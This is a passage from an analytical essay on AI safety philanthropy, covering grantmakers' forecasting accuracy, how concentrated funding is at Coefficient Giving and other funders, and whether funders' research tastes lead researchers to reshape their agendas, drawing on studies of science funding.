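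None of this shows that a committee would have chosen better criminal justice grants than Cockburn did. Sempere named eight grants that he thought fell short, but he had only browsed the organisations' websites. Most of his criticism concerns the choice of cause and the slow exit, which were decisions for Open Philanthropy's leaders. He does suggest that relying on individuals can delay the end of a program. When a funder describes a program as a bet on a person, ending it means telling that person the bet has failed, which people tend to put off.

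In the same year, Open Philanthropy made a similar bet on Lewis Bollard, its officer for farm animal welfare, and said publicly that it worried he was too inexperienced. Coefficient Giving now credits his team with improving the lives of billions of animals. Two cases can't show whether betting on individuals works, but anyone who cites Cockburn's program, which fell short, should also consider Bollard's.

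### How well do grantmakers predict?

The best numerical evidence about grantmakers' judgment comes from their own forecasts. When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) checked these predictions across all of Open Philanthropy's causes. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

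Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated overall. The clearest exception was events they had called more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight.

Someone who predicts a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tosses will land heads. Prieto therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Staff averaged 0.217. They had a fair sense of how uncertain they were, but were only a little better than chance at telling which events would happen. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes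 and might do better if they spent longer.

The sample has several weaknesses. The person who makes a prediction usually also scores it. Staff had not yet scored 487 of the predictions that were due, and these may differ from the rest. The database covers only grants that Open Philanthropy approved, so it can't show whether staff were right to reject others. An investigator who wants a grant approved may also knowingly overstate its prospects.

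For a hits-based funder, the check's biggest limitation is the kind of forecasts staff made. About half covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Many were about hiring, milestones or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Someone could be excellent at predicting whether a new group will hire an analyst on time and still have no idea which group will matter in ten years. So the check is some evidence that grantmakers notice ordinary uncertainty, but very little evidence about whether they can find hits.

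### What would count against the policy?

Julian Hazell, the former AI governance grantmaker, has said that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe in public. He admitted that this amounts to asking for trust, and he advised people considering the job to ask grantmakers for more examples. His explanation is plausible, because an official who changed a policy on a nonprofit's advice may not want the nonprofit's funder to claim the credit. But the same secrecy would hide sensitive failures, such as advice that made a policy worse. Outsiders can't tell whether there are more hidden successes or hidden failures, so claims of unpublished successes shouldn't change their opinion much.

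Even with a complete public record, it would take a long time to disprove a claim that a small share of grants are hits. If 5% of grants are hits and the grants are independent, the chance of 59 failures in a row is slightly less than 5%. If only 1% are hits, it takes 299 failures in a row for the chance to fall below 5%. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so it could eventually collect enough results, but only if it decided in advance what would count as a hit and how long to wait, because otherwise it could always say that a disappointing project hasn't succeeded yet.

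Hits-based grants are especially hard to evaluate in AI safety, because the most important result is that a catastrophe doesn't happen. Neither a good nor a bad outcome over the next 20 years would settle whether the grants were wise. If things go well, funders can say that their grants helped, and critics can say that the danger was never real. If things go badly, funders can say they always knew the odds were poor.

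Smaller findings could still count against the policy. If the applicants MATS narrowly rejected joined the field almost as often as those it accepted, then MATS, the policy's best-known success, would have achieved much less than it seems. If an independent researcher with access to the relevant people and records found that Karnofsky had changed little at OpenAI, the case for the $30 million grant would be very weak. Grantmakers could also record which of their new grants they consider most promising, and ask people who haven't seen the list to judge the results five years later. If the grantmakers' favourites did no better than the rest, we would have little reason to trust their judgment about which long shots to back.

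## Can one grantmaker's research taste set a subfield's agenda?

A grantmaker can change what a field studies even if her favourite grants do no better than her others. Suppose a program officer funds good proposals to study what happens inside AI models because she believes this is the best way to make AI safe. She has set an agenda, rather than just backed some projects, if most new researchers are studying the same subject ten years later because that was where the jobs were. Her research taste, meaning her sense of what is promising before there are results, has then affected many people who never applied to her.

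### From a preference to a field

One person's taste can have this much influence only where few people decide which grants to make. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three people investigating grants, or one for every $52 million it gave away that year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

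MATS places trainees with the technical team and describes the people who would supervise them, including two program officers, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau. Mendel was a research scientist at Apollo Research, and Nadeau studied how to make machine-learning systems robust and interpretable. Both list interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, among their subjects. A funder should want program officers who know the research, but officers from other parts of the field would probably have found different proposals exciting.

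Mendel has written that grantmakers "elicit" proposals as well as evaluate them. He pitches ideas to researchers, writes requests for proposals, and steers applicants towards better-targeted or more ambitious plans. He was answering people who think grantmakers hardly matter because the excellent proposals are obvious anyway. His answer is good, but it also supports the critics, because if grantmakers do a lot of good by changing what people propose, their mistakes about what to propose also do more harm.

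Several people help choose the topics in a request for proposals. According to MATS, a trainee may write a section of a future request under a mentor's guidance, which usually means reviewing the literature and asking many outsiders for their opinions. The mentor still has a lot of influence over whom to ask and what to do when the outsiders disagree.

Recruiting founders gives a funder even more influence. Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from December 2025, argues that perhaps most of the activities that would help with advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. His examples include better model specifications (documents that set out how an AI model should behave) and security software for AI developers. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published a list of initiatives it wanted as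 part of Project Tailwind. It also recruited talent scouts and offered a bounty to anyone who referred a successful founder.

A grantmaker's research taste can set a subfield's agenda very quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If the institute succeeds, a group of mathematicians in AI safety will train students and review one another's papers, partly because a few grantmakers liked the idea.

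Newcomers then learn the field from people who already have funding. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of MATS, and MATS trainees now help it investigate grants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition funding to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation to which it had given $25.6 million the year before. Someone could take a BlueDot course, get a BlueDot grant to change careers, train at MATS and join an organisation Coefficient Giving helped to start. At each stage, her teachers would have good reasons to think their own subject was important.

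A funder's moderate preference can quickly change a growing field. Suppose a field has ten researchers on approach A and ten on approach B, and a funder pays for enough newcomers to make it grow by 50% a year. If two thirds of the newcomers work on A, after five years the field has about 152 researchers, 64% of them on A. With growth of only 5% a year, the same preference would raise A's share to just 54%. Many AI safety researchers are still choosing their subjects, so a program officer can influence them more than researchers in an old field, most of whom chose before the officer arrived.

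### How concentrated is the money?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The table adds each funder's share of the 2026 total and a comparison with Coefficient Giving. The figures leave out government funding and AI companies' own research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Coefficient Giving gives this many times as much in 2026 |
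|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 54% | |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 13% | 4 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 11% | 5 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 5% | 10 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100M | 5% | 10 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | 3% | 16 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2% | 22 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | 2% | 25 |
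| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 1% | 50 |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | 2% | 91 to 250 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, although its giving more than doubles. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of all funders' shares. One divided by that sum is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026. Only a small part of this increase comes from the missing 2025 figure for Astralis.

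Some of these numbers are very rough. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess, and by November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Excluding that amount, Coefficient Giving's share rises to 62%. Some money also appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot uses that money to make grants. Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out several of its largest recent grants, so its 2025 total may be too low.

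The table also counts organisations rather than donors, and some donors give through several organisations. Moskovitz is funding $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, the grantmaking system that Oliver Habryka launched in July. Including these sums, Moskovitz and Tuna provide about 56% of the total. But SFF's and Lightcone's evaluators recommend where those grants go, so the grants reflect tastes other than those of Moskovitz's own staff.

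Coefficient Giving's taste also influences grants that aren't counted in its row. Muehlhauser reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which could give billions. Grantmakers also move between organisations, as when the former governance grantmaker Julian Hazell left for Astralis. The advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program includes Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Twelve rival funders would provide fewer than twelve independent opinions if they all asked the same few people for advice.

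### Is Coefficient Giving a monopsony?

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for large donors, argued in 2026 that Coefficient Giving resembles a monopsonist, the one dominant buyer in a market. He wrote that it gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder "in almost all cases".

His claim was accurate for 2025. Of the seven other funders with a positive figure that year, only Longview gave more than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's total. For 2026 the claim still holds for ten of the twelve other funders, though two of those, Macroscopic and Astralis, are right at the boundary. The two exceptions, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, matter most because together they expect to give 45% as much as Coefficient Giving. Longview is well above a tenth on either of two estimates of its 2026 giving. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated $350 million,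 more than a third of Coefficient Giving's figure, from growth in Longview's published total. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since removed.

Lewars has a better test of concentration: whether another funder could take over if the main one left. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Replacing that would take about $35 million a year, over half of what SFF expects to distribute in 2026 and about a sixth of Longview's total. Coefficient Giving has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give away that much in a year, and funding Resolution would leave either with little for anyone else.

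Smaller organisations have more funders to choose from. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the research group's principal supporters. A researcher who needs $100,000 can apply to a dozen funders, including several that didn't exist or made hardly any grants in 2025.

The comparison with a monopsony only partly fits. A dominant employer can usually hold down wages because workers have nowhere else to go, but Coefficient Giving seems to push them up by encouraging grantees to ask for bigger budgets and higher salaries. Its size mainly affects which work people do. Lewars worries that when one organisation dominates, its blind spots become the field's, and he thinks several smart people in separate organisations will hedge better than the same people in one office. He advises donors and manages a global health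 fund, and admits that this gives him an interest in more donors setting up outside the largest funders.

None of these figures measures concentration within a subfield, which matters more for who sets its agenda. Suppose five funders each give $20 million a year, each to a different topic. Funding for the field as a whole looks spread out, but the researchers on each topic depend on one funder. Coefficient Giving might also provide 54% of the field's money but only 20% of the money for a topic that Macroscopic likes. Measuring this would require sorting several years of grants by research topic, which is tedious but not difficult.

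### One good review and $3.75 million

Reliance on a few people's opinions goes back to Open Philanthropy's first year in AI safety, when it considered adding money to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round of academic grants in case good proposals went unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that program officer Howie Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with help from technical adviser Dario Amodei, and that other staff looked at some of them.

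The best-documented case of taste affecting a grant came the next year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, was working on what it called agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a highly capable agent should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged a fairly extensive review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best.

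According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, technical advisers thought the institute's research agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. There was also a consensus that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's models.

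Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 anyway. It thought MIRI's research might improve, and it gave MIRI credit for being early to describe the problem of aligning an AI's values with ours. The sum was small for Open Philanthropy, but MIRI (2016) called it the largest grant it had ever received and reported a strong chance of renewal.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records an October 2017 renewal of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. Nick Beckstead investigated the grant. Before the renewal, MIRI had published a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

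MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder's explanation that it had come to view MIRI's technical work more favourably after a machine-learning researcher gave one of MIRI's papers a very positive review. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and, in the opinion of at least one of its close advisers, an outstanding researcher. So the grant depended partly on an adviser's opinion of the reviewer as well as the reviewer's taste in mathematics, and the same review from a stranger would probably have had less effect.

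A favourable review is much better evidence if the funder chose the reviewer before knowing what they thought. The judge from the earlier examples approves 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If a funder thinks a project has a 20% chance of being good and this judge likes it, the chance rises to 43%. But if the funder asks five such judges and hears only that at least one liked it, the chance rises to just 27%, because at least one of five judges will usually like even a bad project.

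The review's importance is also easy to exaggerate, since MIRI already had a strong chance of renewal. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million over two years on top of the existing grant, this time listing a committee as the grant investigator. The committee's grant came to slightly more per year than the one Beckstead had investigated, which suggests that MIRI's funding didn't depend on a single enthusiast.

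These grants did not set MIRI's agenda either. MIRI had chosen agent foundations before Open Philanthropy funded it, and most of the money was for general support. The funder's taste had more influence on the scale of the work. Two and a half times as much money per year pays for many more mathematicians, but a funder can also withdraw it. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, listed MIRI among the groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

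The 2016 advisers were arguably right. Deep learning produced the powerful models that now worry people, and much AI safety research studies those models directly. Researchers may have moved in that direction because funders did, or because they saw for themselves how AI was developing.

### Do researchers prefer to fund researchers?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, thinks grantmakers' backgrounds explain the field's bias toward research. He estimates that US AI governance has about three researchers for every person who tries to persuade politicians to act. In 2025 he examined the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of staff at five major AI safety funders to see whether their backgrounds showed a similar imbalance.

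He found 15 people with mainly academic-style backgrounds and only one clear expert in political advocacy. Five more were close calls, and ten had some minor political experience. He counted each close call as half an advocate and each person with minor experience as 15% of one, which gave him the equivalent of five advocates. He also added half a researcher for each close call and for three of the people with minor political experience, which gave him the equivalent of 19 researchers, or almost four per advocate. He concluded that grantmakers probably fund so much research because they are comfortable with it and know the people who do it.

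The count depends heavily on his choices. The ratio is 15 to 1 if we include only the clear cases, but 23 to 16 if we count everyone with any relevant experience and let people count on both sides. He put recent graduates in the research group and didn't count policy work at a Washington think tank as advocacy. His close calls seem to include jobs that Longview hadn't filled yet. He looked only at governance staff for some funders but included everyone who might evaluate a grant for others. He left out SFF's anonymous recommenders.

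Green-Lowe also had a personal stake, because Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund his organisation, but he sent the funders a draft so they could correct mistakes. Even on the most generous count, only one person across five funders had a clear career in advocacy, which seems low for organisations that wanted to influence governments.

His explanation for the imbalance is less convincing than the count. American law would produce much the same pattern, since a private foundation like Good Ventures can't fund political campaigns and faces severe limits on supporting lobbying. He cited SFF as a funder with above-average political experience, yet it blocked quick grants to advocacy groups in 2026. The company that runs SFF says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, which looks more like institutional caution than a researcher's preference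 for research.

In the comments on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a reader challenged a similar complaint by pointing to several more policy grants of over $1 million that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, including grants to GovAI, the Center for a New American Security and Global Shield. The post's author replied that she had mainly been looking for groups that are free to lobby, and believed these were all ordinary charities. Both had a point, because a funder can spend heavily on AI policy without paying for much political pressure.

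Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which may soon provide a better test. If backgrounds matter as much as Green-Lowe thinks, the share of its policy money that goes to advocacy should rise over the next few years. A rise wouldn't be proof, since Coefficient Giving may have hired Watney because it had already decided to fund more advocacy, but no change would count against Green-Lowe's view.

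### Why a funder might be right to choose topics

Forty-three of the people who work on grants at Coefficient Giving are on AI-focused teams, and they don't all think alike. Unlike Claire Zabel's team, the other AI teams hedge across different guesses about when transformative AI will arrive. According to Smith, Berger was a bit sceptical about the focus on novel problems like AI when he joined. But disagreement only helps applicants if someone who likes a project can get it approved, and most topics have very few people working on them.

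Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals have also been fairly broad, including the one on AI governance that it closed in 2026. Its training and recruitment team still accepts general applications for work that doesn't fit any listed program. A researcher who thinks the official topics are misguided can apply, although the grantmaker who reads her application may have chosen those topics.

Muehlhauser argues for recruiting founders on the grounds that nobody was doing the work. If no one has proposed a good way to secure AI models against theft, a funder who asks for one isn't overruling researchers' choices. But the argument is weaker if talented founders are scarce, and Coefficient Giving also describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress". A founder recruited to fill a gap on the funder's list doesn't start something else, and her own idea might have been better.

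A grantmaker's influence on a subfield's agenda depends a lot on how much freedom founders have once they get the money. The notice for Project Tailwind on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* promises "substantial founder autonomy". Resolution is building on research that Irving will lead, and Coefficient Giving credits Redwood, not its own staff, with pioneering AI control. In both cases the funder was partly choosing people, who then made most of the scientific decisions. That leaves much more room for surprises than funding a project the funder designed.

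A selection process can still reduce the variety. Coefficient Giving may invite especially strong Tailwind candidates straight to a short pitch meeting, and it doesn't expect to reply to all the others. It automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly about catastrophic risks from AI. That is reasonable for a small team expecting many submissions, but an applicant may not get the hour needed to explain an idea like the macroeconomic policies that Karnofsky once found so hard to convey.

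Young fields need some direction. A newcomer from physics can waste a year on a question that experienced researchers know is hopeless. A public list of good problems helps newcomers avoid this, and other researchers can argue with it. A program officer's strong preferences are more dangerous when they aren't written down, because then only the officer's friends and existing grantees know what to propose.

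The growth of other funders is probably the best reason to worry less about one grantmaker's influence, but most of the new money in 2026 comes from organisations that have been in AI safety for years. The summer *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the OpenAI Foundation was the only newcomer among the big funders, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in many donors new to the cause. Since then Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years through a fund that supports people rather than set projects. That is welcome, but it works out to €7 million to €17 million a year, and it would take a great many funds of that size to match Coefficient Giving.

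### Telling influence from good judgment

If a funder and a field both favour the same research, the funder may have pushed the field, or both may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. Agreement among funders is hard to interpret for the same reason. After the Center for AI Policy had trouble raising money, one reader warned against rescuing an organisation that every other major funder had turned down, because funders often have private information they can't publish. But the Center said that one funder's reasons included hearing from third parties that it wasn't a good opportunity. If all the funders heard this from the same people, their agreement was little stronger as evidence than a single opinion.

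Separating a grantmaker's influence from its judgment requires cases where funding changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Good Ventures provided one in 2024, when it stopped funding several topics and said the decision did not reflect on the quality of the grantees' work. If those topics then shrank compared with similar ones it kept funding, they depended on its money. If other donors replaced it and the researchers carried on, its influence was smaller than critics fear. The moral status of AI systems would be an interesting case, because Longview and Macroscopic support work on it and Good Ventures became open to funding it again in October 2025.

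Staff changes offer another test. Three of the people who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants left in 2021, and the team has since grown under new people. If the subjects of its grants changed abruptly with the staff, and no new research result explained the change, that would be evidence of personal taste. If they hardly changed, either the organisation's strategy matters more than the individuals, or it hires people with similar views.

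Before publishing its next list of topics, a funder could also ask researchers at AI companies and government institutes, who don't need its money, to rank the candidate topics without seeing the funder's ranking. Close agreement would suggest shared judgment. If the outside researchers disagreed and the field moved towards the funder's list anyway, the list probably caused the shift. The funder would have to choose the outside researchers with some care, because many safety researchers at companies and institutes came through MATS.

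Much of the data for these tests already exists. Trace, a database Manifund launched in August 2026, now covers more than 4,900 AI safety grants from over 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. Someone could sort those grants by topic and compare them with published papers. It would be much harder to find out what applicants had wanted to study before they read the call for proposals.

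## Do researchers shape their agendas to please funders?

Suppose a researcher wants to study how AI models acquire goals during training, but she thinks the main funder in her field would rather pay for tools that detect deceptive models. She could describe the same experiments as a step towards detecting deception. She could change their scope, perhaps by dropping the theory and adding tests on a commercial model. She could give up her question and build a detector. Or she could leave AI safety for work that doesn't depend on this funder.

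Of the four responses, only rewording a proposal leaves the research unchanged. Outsiders can easily mistake rewording for a change of research question. If someone sorted grants by topic to see how a funder had influenced the field, this researcher's old experiments would count as new work on deception. The funder could make the same mistake and conclude that researchers agree with it more than they do.

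Rewording a proposal can also change the research later, if the funder asks at renewal for the results on deception that the proposal promised. In *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) sorts researchers' strategies into changing their resource environment, acquiring resources, using them, and adapting the content of their research. Laudel argues that all of these strategies end up affecting content, though only the last does so openly.

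### Why a sincere researcher might fit the funder's taste

Suppose a researcher's own best project would do 10 units of good and has a 20% chance of getting a grant. A project tailored to the funder's taste would do 6 units of good but has a 50% chance. The expected values are 10 × 0.2 = 2 and 6 × 0.5 = 3, so even an honest researcher who wants only to do good has reason to propose the tailored project.

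Now suppose she can also apply to a second funder, who has a 25% chance of supporting her own project and no interest in the fitted one. The chance that both funders refuse her own project is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so her chance of a grant for it rises from 20% to 40%. Her own project now has an expected value of 4, so she should propose that one.

This works only because the second funder has different preferences. If the two funders had the same preferences, both projects would gain, and the one fitted to those preferences would stay ahead.

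| Funders she can apply to | Expected value of her own project | Expected value of the fitted project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Two, and the second likes only her own project | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Two with the same taste | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Three with the same taste | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Four with the same taste | 5.9 | 5.6 |

A researcher's own project becomes the better choice for her only when at least four like-minded funders decide independently. One funder who disagrees with the others helps her more than two who agree with them.

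She may also need the salary. Suppose any grant is worth another 10 units to her. Even with the helpful second funder, the two projects are then equally attractive, since 20 × 0.4 and 16 × 0.5 both equal 8. If she needs the money more than that, she does better to propose the project that suits the funder's taste. A professor with a permanent job can therefore more easily propose what she likes than someone at a nonprofit with four months of money left.

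Tailoring proposals to a funder's taste can leave the whole field worse off if the number of grants is fixed. Suppose 100 researchers compete for 20 grants. If they all propose their own best projects, the winners do 200 units of good. If they all tailor their proposals instead, nobody's stands out, and the winners do 120 units. A funder with money to spare could respond by making more grants, but Coefficient Giving has been short of staff to investigate proposals.

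### What scientists say they would rather study

In 2021 the founders of Fast Grants, a COVID-19 funding program, asked the scientists it had supported what they would do if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. In the results that a16z published, 78% said they would change their research program "a lot", 81% said their program would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people consider unlikely.

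These were successful scientists, many of them at leading universities, so it is striking that so few were content with what they were doing. But only 81 people answered, and all of them had won grants from an unusual funder. Respondents could have meant very different things by "a lot", and people can easily say they would be more ambitious with unrestricted money. The question also covered every kind of restriction, including rules about what a grant can pay for. A scientist who wanted to move money from equipment to salaries could have given the same answer as one who was studying a subject she didn't believe in.

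Interviews give a better idea of how researchers adapt. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside money. The physicists developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries, which had different funding conditions, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was.

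In *The 'Quality Myth'*, Laudel (2006) used interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian experimental physicists to test the assumption that being good is enough to win a grant. If it were, researchers would have little reason to adapt their agendas to please funders.

The closest parallel to AI safety is at the University of Copenhagen, where one private foundation with ties to a large pharmaceutical company funds two biomedical research centres through ten-year grants. Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen (2022), in *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, interviewed five scientists from these centres and five from an ordinary department in the same faculty.

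Scientists in both groups said they had to frame or "twist" their research more than before to suit funders. Some also chose topics with funding in mind. One centre scientist said that if his group had ten projects with early data, it would choose those that best fitted a call for proposals, even if he would rather work on a more interesting one that had nothing to do with cancer or the brain. Another had started out driven by curiosity but was moving towards cancer drugs because they were more "grant worthy". A department scientist now switched topics more often in the hope of finding one that would get funded.

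All five centre scientists nevertheless said they could mostly pursue research that interested them, while four of the five in the department said they could not. A generous funder seems to give a lot of freedom to people whose interests already match its own. One department scientist thought the university recruited people within the foundations' areas of interest and pushed others out, and another said the faculty had lost its last physiologist in one specialty. A funder can change what a university studies in this way even if no scientist changes her mind. Surveys of current grant holders will miss this change because they exclude the people who left.

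Ten interviews can't show how common any of this is. Kladakis and colleagues say they are reporting perceptions and can't tell whether the struggling scientists lacked money because of their topics or because others did better work. They also cite data showing that 15 Danish funders, public and private, largely favoured the same few research areas. A Danish kidney researcher with 15 places to apply may therefore be in much the same position as the researcher in the model whose two funders share the same preferences.

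### How much it costs to redirect a scientist

The best evidence against this worry is that it is very hard to get established scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied who applied for this money and what they published before and after.

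Scientists mostly applied when the topic was close to what they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a short account of the research, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Offering more money also attracted applicants, but had a much smaller effect.

From these choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before changing her research by 30%, far more than any common NIH grant provides. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a fairly small change of direction would require an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. Both estimates are large, though the exact figures depend on the statistical model.

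Even the scientists who won funding shifted their research only temporarily. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the NIH's chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) concludes that the extra cost of targeted funding may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. But that extra cost does suggest that a program officer can't get an experienced researcher to abandon her long-standing research agenda with encouragement and a $200,000 grant.

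Scientists can be reluctant to change subjects for a funder even though 78% of the Fast Grants recipients wanted to change their work a lot. The survey asked about moving to subjects they preferred, while Myers measured how much scientists would need to be paid to move to subjects a funder preferred. Many scientists had also chosen their subjects years earlier, when they needed their first grants. Someone who picked a fundable specialty at 30 and built a laboratory around it may regret the choice at 50 and still find it too hard to leave.

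AI safety researchers are probably easier to redirect. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and staff, while a researcher who runs experiments on language models can often study a different behaviour with the same computers and most of the same skills. Many people in the field are also new and have no earlier specialty to give up. But the grants are smaller than Myers's $4 million, and those from Coefficient Giving's technical team averaged less than $800,000 in 2025. Myers's results are therefore more reassuring about professors with established research programs than about new researchers choosing their first project.

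### Rejected applicants may change course too

A call for proposals may also affect people who receive no money from it. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research made between 2011 and 2018, each on a type of research the foundation wanted to strengthen. They used software to measure how similar scientists' papers were to the text of each call, then compared applicants with non-applicants in the same fields with similar publication records, including similar trends over the previous five years.

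Over the five years after a funding call, applicants' research moved towards the call's topic by about 12% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants' research did. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, this modest shift would take a scientist from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Surprisingly, rejected applicants moved almost as far as applicants overall, and Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference between funded and rejected applicants.

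They suspect that writing the application causes the change. Scientists read about a new subject, think up projects and find collaborators, then look for another way to do the work. Winners may have moved no further than losers because some winners had proposed research already under way and then went on to something else. In that case, winners mainly reworded descriptions of their existing research, while some losers changed their questions.

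The result is hard to reconcile with Myers, who found that winners of NIH grants did move further than losers for a few years. His comparison is better evidence on that point because it relies on budget limits that had nothing to do with the applicants. The Swedish data have the advantage of including people who never applied, but scientists already planning to move towards a subject would be more likely to answer a call about it. Mancuso and Broström (2026) say in the published version of the study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, that they haven't definitively separated the effect of a call from the kind of people who respond to it.

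If the Swedish pattern holds in AI safety, a funder that rejects nine out of ten applicants could influence the field mostly through the applicants it rejects. Its list of grants would then be a poor guide to its influence.

### The evidence from AI safety is anecdotal

Nobody seems to have asked a representative group of AI safety researchers the question that Fast Grants asked its recipients. A more precise version would ask what fraction of their grant money they would spend significantly differently if they could. The survey would have to be anonymous, because a researcher who publicly admits tailoring a proposal is telling her funder that it didn't get her best idea. For the same reason, the lack of public complaints is weak evidence that researchers don't tailor their proposals.

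The most direct testimony comes from Jack Lewars, the donor adviser who compares Coefficient Giving to a monopsonist. He writes that he has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He doesn't identify the organisations or say whether any of them worked on AI, and much of his own work is in global health. A charity that gets most of its money from one source would be careless not to ask. Asking becomes a problem if the answer determines what the charity does, and Lewars doesn't say whether or how often that happened.

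Coefficient Giving's own instructions to applicants are better evidence that fitting in with a funder's outlook can help. It told them in its request for proposals on AI governance that knowing the broad perspective behind its AI grants would likely improve their odds. In the same sentence, it said it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its staff, who also disagree with one another.

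An applicant who knows that the staff worry mainly about catastrophes can explain why her project matters for catastrophes, even if she disagrees with them about how one might happen. She would be rewording her proposal, which helps the reader. But someone who has to explain her whole view of AI from scratch will find it harder to make her case in a form she was advised to complete within an hour.

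Some of the other terms gave applicants reasons to change the scope of their work. Coefficient Giving preferred to leave projects costing less than $200,000 a year to other funders, though it would consider them if those funders had refused. A researcher with an $80,000 project could apply elsewhere first or expand it. Coefficient Giving also expected organisations seeking unrestricted money to plan work similar to their past successes. That is a sensible test of whether a group can deliver, but it also means that a group that once adapted its work to win a grant has a reason to continue in the same direction.

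Julian Hazell, the former governance grantmaker, has said he had to be careful when writing to applicants because a badly worded email from a grantmaker can carry more weight than intended. For example, if he asked out of curiosity whether a group had considered working on European policy, the group might hire a European policy expert.

Hazell also expected more applicants to try to deceive him than did, and found the vast majority relatively honest. This is only partly reassuring, because the researcher in the model is honest too. She proposes a useful project and would carry it out as promised, but a grantmaker wouldn't know she had a better project in mind unless he asked.

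### When a funder's influence is useful

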